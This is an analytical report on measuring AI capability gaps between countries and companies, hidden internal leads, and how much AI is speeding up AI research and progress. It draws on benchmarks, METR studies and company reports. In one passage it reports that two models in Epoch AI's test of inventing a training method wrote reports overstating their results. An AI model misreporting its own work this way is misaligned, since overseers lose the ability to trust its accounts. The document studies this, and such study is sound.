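The very short estimates for Kimi K3 come from other scales. scaling01 points out that agents and short programming jobs make up 58 percent of the weight in the index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, and that the index does not adjust for each benchmark's difficulty. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a ranking of models on building the visible parts of web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American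 Enterprise Institute also concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes, tested only cybersecurity, and The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American systems in that field by a wide margin.

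Some analysts measure the gap as a percentage difference in performance instead of in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models performed 6 percent worse than American ones in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the shortfall at around 3 percent in October. These figures are hard to use in a plan that depends on how much time a lead provides. On a test with a maximum score, the percentage gap also shrinks as both sides approach the top, whether or not the follower is catching up.

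The broader and more carefully controlled measurements of 2026 are consistent with a gap of roughly four to eight months. CAISI's measurements are harder to distort than a developer's own, but they can be released late. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

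### The gap among American companies

The top American companies are much closer together. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's best ECI score was less than a point above OpenAI's, equivalent to about three weeks of progress. Google's best was 157.1, slightly below Kimi K3's, although its recent entries came from its smaller Flash line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took first place with 166. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. That two-point lead is equivalent to less than two months of progress, and it depended on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

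Epoch AI also tests models on jobs its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 65 percent. A month later their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied at the top of the ECI. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found them 17 points apart on the staff tasks, with GPT-6.2 Astra still at 65 percent.

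Nobody has a long enough record on these tasks to convert a seventeen-point lead into months. If the two rounds of grading are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra stood where Claude Fable 5.1 had stood one release earlier, so the lead could be a matter of weeks. Anthropic also doesn't lead on every test of practical work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weakness in software engineering.

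The way a test is run can also change which model leads. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup. Astra therefore leads by 21 points if its adapted-setup score is used, but trails by about 9 points when both models use the standard setup.

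Both setups can be justified. MindStudio, writing about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, explains that the adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, which shipped products may also do. The problem is comparing a model's result with the adapter to other models' results without it, as OpenAI's launch chart did.

Public tests can't reliably show whether either of the top two companies has a two-month lead, or even which one is ahead. A company whose safety plan needs a lead of that size should treat it as unproven, even if the latest index shows one. The American lead over China is better supported, because it appears in both ECI and CAISI's private tests. But estimates of its size differ by several months, so they are too imprecise to support a plan that works with an eight-month lead but fails with a four-month one.

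### The hidden lead

All of these comparisons use release dates. A developer may have been using a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, and may already have a better one by the release date. The gap between its best internal model and its best released one is called its hidden lead.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer's employees getting a model well before the public. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not in its final form. Anthropic released it to a limited group six weeks later, on 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same strength, on 9 June, three and a half months after employees got Mythos Preview.

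scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, while the best public model in late February had 156.2. That difference is four months of progress at the usual rate. Looking back gives a shorter figure, because OpenAI released a model above 161 on 23 April, two months after Anthropic's staff got access. Even two months may exaggerate Anthropic's advantage, since OpenAI's staff presumably had their model before its release as well.

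Delays before release affect a gap only when the two sides' delays differ. If both hold their models back for six weeks, every date moves by the same amount and the look-back gap is unchanged. In general:

true gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

If an American company waits six weeks to release a model and a Chinese company waits two, a public gap of 4.4 months becomes an actual gap of 5.3. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* makes a much larger correction. It puts the gap at under two months if Mythos is left out, and at about six months if Anthropic's internal use of Mythos and Moonshot's quicker releases are counted.

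Public indexes miss hidden models because outsiders can't run them. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score, and Mythos Preview does not appear in its September table. CAISI had access to Mythos Preview and could include it in a test of building software exploits, where it scored 57 percent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. A government with access can therefore see part of the lead that the public can't. Companies know more about their own position. Anthropic runs a private version of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, as the reference page *Epoch AI* describes. But the private scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, and Anthropic can't run its rivals' secret models either.

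Mathematics results from late 2026 provide some further evidence of how far ahead the leading developers are. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI published its own AI refutation ten days later. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

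These proofs show that both companies have very strong models the public can't use, but not how many months ahead those models are. A proof gives no score on a common scale, and an outsider can't tell how much computing it took or whether a released model with the same resources would have found it. The timing of the proofs is better evidence of the gap between the two companies. They refuted the same hypothesis within weeks of each other, and on 23 November both released AI proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). That is some evidence that neither is secretly far ahead of the other, at least in mathematics, though a company that hears of a rival's result may hurry to publish its own.

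### Chips, research compute and spending

Developers need chips before they can train a model, so measures of AI inputs, such as chip supply, can change well before a lead does. If a follower's chip supply grows faster than the leader's, a planner has reason to expect the lead to shrink, even while the benchmark gap is still large.

It is hard to say how much smaller, because developers turn computing power into capability at very different rates. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 3.6 × 10²⁴. Grok 3 used almost a hundred times as much computing, yet the two scored within a point of each other on the ECI. DeepSeek's model came out several months later and could draw on what others had learned in the meantime. But GPT-5 came out only a month after Grok 4 and scored higher, with what Epoch AI speculatively estimates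 was about an eighth of the computing.

Research compute, the part of a company's computing power that goes to experiments and training rather than to serving customers, should be a better guide to its lead than its total number of chips. But research compute is harder to observe, because the same chips can do either job and only the company knows how it divides them. Spending is an even less precise guide than the chip total, because it covers salaries and serving customers as well as research, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries.

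Chips also matter after training. scaling01 notes that the number and quality of a country's chips determine how many copies of a model it can run and how fast. A country that can run ten times as many copies as another could be far ahead even if their models are equally good, and benchmark scores would not show the difference.

Input measures can also help predict how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, which benchmark gaps don't measure. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider this question. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own computing power, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A follower that relies heavily on distillation would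 lose some of its speed if the leader stopped releasing better models, whereas one with plenty of its own chips and researchers could keep going. Two followers that are both seven months behind today could therefore respond quite differently to a pause.

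## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI researchers

Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up research, because no company does the same year of research both with and without AI. Analysts have to infer the speed-up from evidence that appears at different times. Tests of what models can do come first, since a model must be capable of a task before a researcher can delegate it. Changes in how fast individual researchers work come later, and changes in whole research organizations come last. Earlier evidence leaves more time to respond but is a weaker guide to the speed-up.

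### What models can do on research tasks

AI models are much better at some kinds of work in AI research than at others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025 with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It distinguishes engineering tasks, such as writing code, fixing bugs and keeping an experiment from crashing, from scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which ideas deserve computing power.

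CSET's ladder of automation has four rungs. On the engineering rung, an AI writes code to a researcher's instructions. On the experiments rung, it can set up a test, run it and analyze the results. On the ideation rung, it proposes ideas worth testing, and on the strategy rung, it chooses a research program and divides the computing budget among its parts. CSET also separates leading indicators, which change before research accelerates, from trailing indicators, which confirm the acceleration afterwards. Test results on research tasks are leading indicators, while budgets and staff numbers are trailing ones.

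In mid-2025 AI helped mostly with engineering. One machine learning researcher told the workshop that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier developer had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Epoch AI has since drawn up a finer scale that rates more than sixty research tasks, in six categories, from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, but repeating them every few months would show whether automation is reaching higher-level research tasks or only becoming more complete on lower-level ones.

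The best-known measure of ability on engineering tasks is the time horizon: the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To measure it, METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve of this form:

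P(success) = σ(β × log₂(*h* / *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human expert, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the model succeeds half the time. If β is 0.7, the success rate reaches 80 percent on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours has an 80 percent horizon of two hours.

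The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster after 2024.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, which is less than an experienced employee would do on a familiar project. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and results vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

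The horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Why these abilities are getting harder to measure

To find a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. As with other benchmarks, the estimate gets less precise as a model nears the maximum score, and one faulty task can then change it a lot.

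Human baselines are also less certain for long tasks, because paying several experts to spend a week on the same problem is expensive and some of them will fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to see how much this matters. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, and a trigger such as "a horizon of 40 hours" is less reliable than it looks.

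METR revised its approach in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that the results showed some abilities still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

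Developers train models partly by trial and error, rewarding answers that a computer can check. That works well for code and mathematics but much less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good and even experts disagree. Skill at choosing research directions is hard to measure for the same reasons. An automatic checker can grade a thousand programs overnight, but METR's researchers have to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether they would use it.

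Records from inside AI companies show much shorter time horizons than benchmark trends do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running trained models, so their ability is uneven even within engineering. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80 percent success. The results were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of the gap probably arises because METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas work inside a company depends on existing code and colleagues' unwritten knowledge.

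### Testing whether models can invent a training method

Epoch AI tested ideation more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models wrote reports that overstated their results.

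The test works only on models that do not already know the human method. Two newer models did know of it, so their better scores are not evidence of invention, though even they did not fully solve the task. Epoch AI would need a new unpublished method for each generation of models. One method is also a small sample, and the comparison may be harsh on the models. The human method became known because it worked, while many other ideas that people tried failed, and each model had to match that success with a limited budget. Still, the result shows that in mid-2026, models that were strong at engineering were not equally strong at coming up with ideas.

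An earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), found the same pattern. Kirgis and colleagues gave well-equipped agents the central questions of two good unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the failures to limits such as a lack of creativity and judgment. The team plans to repeat the experiment regularly, which would make it a signpost.

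AI's recent proofs in mathematics complicate this picture because they required original ideas. But a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof, and nothing comparable can confirm that a research direction is worth a year of work. Takeoff speed depends partly on how much of AI research can be checked as reliably as mathematics, which is still unknown. Many training methods have measurable results, so AI's success in mathematics could extend to AI research.

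### How much faster individual researchers work

A model that can do a task may not make the people who use it more productive. In the first half of 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

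That finding is now out of date, since it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, though both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the experiment had stopped working properly.

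Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Of the participants, 30 to 50 percent withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another never completed any of the tasks that METR assigned to the no-AI group.

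This bias can be strong. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI saves 25 percent of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps from the trial, the measured saving is only 8 percent.

Timing became unreliable too, because some developers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while they waited. METR has considered giving everyone the same fixed tasks, paying more for short and intense experiments, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop developers from choosing tasks selectively, but even more of them might refuse to join. As a signpost, this kind of trial becomes less accurate as people come to depend on AI.

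### What researchers report about themselves

Companies can instead ask their researchers how much AI speeds them up, which is cheap and needs no control group. In late 2025, wunan posted on the forum LessWrong about a survey of heavy users at Anthropic, who estimated their speed-up from the model Claude Opus 4.5. The median was 2x, but a few very high answers pulled the mean above 3x. Hjalmar Wijk, whose comments the post quotes, suspected that the figures were inflated. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12x by November 2026.

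| Period | People | How measured | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Open-source developers | Randomized trial | 0.84 |
| From August 2025 | Developers returning for the second trial | Randomized trial, probably biased low | 1.2 |
| Late 2025 | Heavy users at Anthropic | Survey | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| Late 2026 | Anthropic staff with internal models | Informal reports | About 12 |

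The rows do not form a trend, because both the people and the method change from one to the next. An increase is believable, since models improved greatly over this period, but nobody can say how much of the rise from 1.2 to 12 is real.

METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to argue, in February 2026, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended larger samples, finer options and better wording.

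Better surveys also separate speed from value. In its questionnaire, METR (2026) asks both how much faster people work with AI and how much more value they produce, but warns that respondents find such questions hard to answer accurately. Speed can increase much more than value. Kwa, a researcher at METR, suggests that AI might speed people up more than twentyfold on minor code that nobody would have written before, and that such code might be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. Someone who used AI to write twenty times as much code, all of it minor, would then produce only one to four times as much value.

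### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from inside a frontier developer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

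METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's private version of the ECI. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

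When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's older models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

A company can also go faster by buying more chips or hiring more people, so an acceleration over time does not by itself show that AI sped up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If that means four fifths of the extra progress, Anthropic would now be going at 1.2 times its old rate without AI help, and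 AI makes it about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1 at the top. News reports left out most of this uncertainty. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by stating that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

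Outsiders can't check the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Because readers have to rely on METR's judgment, the estimate deserves more weight than a company's own survey but less than a result others could reproduce.

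It did surprise some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, whose plans for different lengths of lead appeared earlier, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Because the measurement is this uncertain, informed people can disagree for months about whether Anthropic has reached a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous capabilities. The threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress", which means progress that is, or is likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Plausible values for the speedup range from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment,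 thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of mid-July may already have passed an early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Agent-workdays and other organizational measures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organization was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday. In June the agents' total had still been below the humans', according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

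An agent-workday measures effort. If each one were worth a full human workday, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times the labor of its human staff alone. But agents can spend hours on work that a person later throws away, and a researcher who runs four at once may have time to read the results of only two. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than these figures. The ratio is useful mainly as an early sign that researchers are reorganizing their work, since it more than tripled in about two months. A company could raise it simply by leaving agents running, so it would be a poor trigger for regulation.

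In November, a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorted its measures into inputs (such as agent use and how researchers spend their time), process (such as research activity) and outputs (such as experiments and the company's own version of the ECI). This division is helpful because if inputs rise steeply and outputs do not, something between them is holding research back.

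Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics, some for the extent of automation and others for its effects on AI progress and on human oversight. Several of them are ordinary management figures:

| Metric | A change that would suggest more automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Less time writing code, more time choosing ideas and checking AI's work | A reorganization of teams |
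| Compute distribution | More computing power goes to agents that do research | An unusual gap between large training runs |
| Capital share of research spending | Spending on computing grows faster than spending on staff | Higher chip prices |
| Researcher headcount | Progress continues while hiring slows | A shortage of money or of candidates |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI has more say in which projects go ahead | A looser definition of "high-stakes" |

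The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to equipment and computing instead of people. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on researchers has a capital share of 60 percent. If a year later it spends $16 billion on computing and still spends $4 billion on researchers, the share is 80 percent. AI may have replaced hiring, or the company may have trained a much larger model. The compute distribution helps distinguish these explanations because it shows whether the extra chips were used for research agents or one big training run.

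Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric tracks automation well and that the metrics work best together. They worry particularly about cases where AI makes more of the important decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work. A company can collect most of the figures in the table fairly easily. Time allocation takes more effort to collect, but it may be the most valuable because it shows which parts of research AI has not yet sped up.

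### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast research

Suppose a research project takes ten days without AI: eight for coding and running experiments, and two for deciding what to test and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the eight days of work ten times faster, that part takes 0.8 days. The other two days have not changed, so the project takes 2.8 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if *f* is the share of the original time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster those tasks become, then

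speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

With *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the formula gives 3.6. Computer engineers call it Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

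If coding is 80 percent of the work and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. Making coding instant would raise that speed-up only to 5, while extending the same tenfold help to 95 percent of the work would raise it to 6.9. Planners should therefore pay more attention to AI's first real successes in ideation and strategy than to another large gain in coding.

The formula also helps check claims about code. If coding takes half of researchers' time and each project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can't more than double the useful code they produce. When a company reports a much larger increase, either AI is speeding up the other work too or much of the new code is worth little. Kwa's July 2026 note, published by METR (2026), gives some reasons why the new code might be worth little: AI may write longer programs to do the same job,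 and researchers may produce code for enjoyment that adds nothing to their research. Others at METR disagreed with the note's assumptions.

The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, which AI can change. Researchers who can run experiments easily may test twenty ideas instead of thinking hard about which two to try, and so replace slow work with fast work. But AI also creates new work, such as checking its code. If that adds one day to the project in the example, the project takes 3.8 days and the speed-up falls to 2.6.

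Limited computing power lowers the result further. Researchers who think of experiments 3.6 times as fast still have to wait for chips to run them on. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labor and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × compute)

If AI multiplies effective labor by 3.6 and compute stays the same, discoveries come √3.6, or 1.9, times as fast. These discoveries improve algorithms, which lets a company get more capability out of the same chips. Capability also grows because companies train on more chips every year, and faster researchers don't speed that up. If algorithms and chips each used to provide half of progress, a tenfold gain in most research tasks makes total progress (1 + 1.9)/2, or about 1.4, times as fast.

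Cotra runs the argument in the other direction, starting from METR's estimate for Anthropic. If total progress has doubled and the growth of training compute hasn't changed, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. Squaring that range gives 4 to 9 times as much effective labor. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that the present figure is about 10. Kwa gives a lower estimate, that researchers working about 3.5 times as fast would double the output of research and development. The two estimates are closer than they seem, because Kwa leaves growth in compute out of the total, and doubling the rate of discovery in Cotra's model requires four times as much labor.

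Cotra notes that a tenfold increase fits the figure of 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The match is weak support because people estimate their own speed badly, and the calculation is very sensitive to how much labor matters. Making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times as much labor if labor and compute count equally, which means an exponent of 0.5 for labor. It takes about 5 times as much if the exponent is 0.7 and about 39 times as much if it is 0.3. No published measurement shows which exponent is right for a frontier developer. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

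## Detecting an acceleration in AI progress itself

Reports about researchers' productivity can't show how fast AI is improving, because nobody has measured how research effort turns into progress at a frontier developer. An analyst can avoid that problem by plotting capability against time and looking for a change in slope. If the best models still gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a fast takeoff has not begun, even if Anthropic's staff feel twelve times as productive. One may be under way if the gain rises to 40 points a year.

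### Epoch AI's test on four metrics

Record scores arrive unevenly, which can easily make a steady trend look as if it has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested which kinds of curve best predict later scores. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools.

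Epoch AI compared eight curves, the simplest of which was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all others. A third allowed a single break wherever the data suggested one. The other five bent upward, each more sharply than the last, ending with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

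A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions for the next six months were from the real scores. It then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because a company that releases more often can appear to be progressing faster. The main conclusions held in all four.

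Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of separate lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the upward curves did almost as well on individual metrics, so the test could not distinguish a single bend from an ongoing acceleration. The difference matters to planners because progress settles at a new steady pace after a single bend, while an ongoing acceleration could be the start of a fast takeoff.

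WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

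In an update using scores up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier advanced 14 ECI points a year with reasoning models, up from 6 with earlier models.

### Why a bend does not reveal its cause

People were mostly responsible for the upward bend in the graph of AI progress in 2024. Within a few months, companies began to use much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), and their models began to reason at length and use more computing power to answer each question. The models of the time were too weak to have done much of the research behind these changes. The graph would look the same if an AI had invented the same training methods.

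The shape of the graph after a bend gives some clues about the cause. An unusually large training run should produce a jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. A better training method may raise the pace for as long as developers can keep extending the method. If AI is improving AI, the slope should keep getting steeper. Telling these causes apart requires results from several more models, and the causes can overlap.

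It is hard to tell how much AI progress has accelerated when the change is recent, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. In the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic split the history of its private index at one of three recent models and compared the slopes before and after. Progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on the model chosen. The range is wide because only a few models had advanced Anthropic's frontier and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the newest one precisely.

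Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and found that they had made them without significant help from AI. Staff had also credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions, but on inspection these were smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Besides, the slope leading up to a model reflects help from earlier models, so Mythos Preview's own contribution would appear only in its successors.

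Anthropic's remaining reason depended on how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic thought doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or a productivity gain of about 40 times. Cotra's model gives a similar figure if labor counts for much less than computing power (an exponent of 0.3). By November, METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, while staff were reporting a productivity gain of about 12 times. If both figures are right and AI caused most of the change, Anthropic's April estimate of the gain needed was too high.

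Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered other explanations for the jump seen with Mythos Preview. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with rivals on some benchmarks. Anthropic might also have used far more computing power than usual for training; the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was much larger. Or models might have been learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that help with tasks of any length. Todd found the fluke and the large training run the most plausible, and thought AI's help to researchers was too small to explain the jump.

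### Progress since October 2025

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check on METR's finding that Anthropic's private index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. The rates below use only the best score at the start and end of each period, so an error of two or three points in one score can change them noticeably.

| | March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
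|---|---|---|---|
| Best Anthropic model | 13 points a year | 22 points a year | 1.7 |
| Best model from any company | 15 points a year | 18 points a year | 1.2 |

Anthropic also accelerated on the public index, but part of its gain came from catching up. At the end of September 2025 its best model was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic had the highest score.

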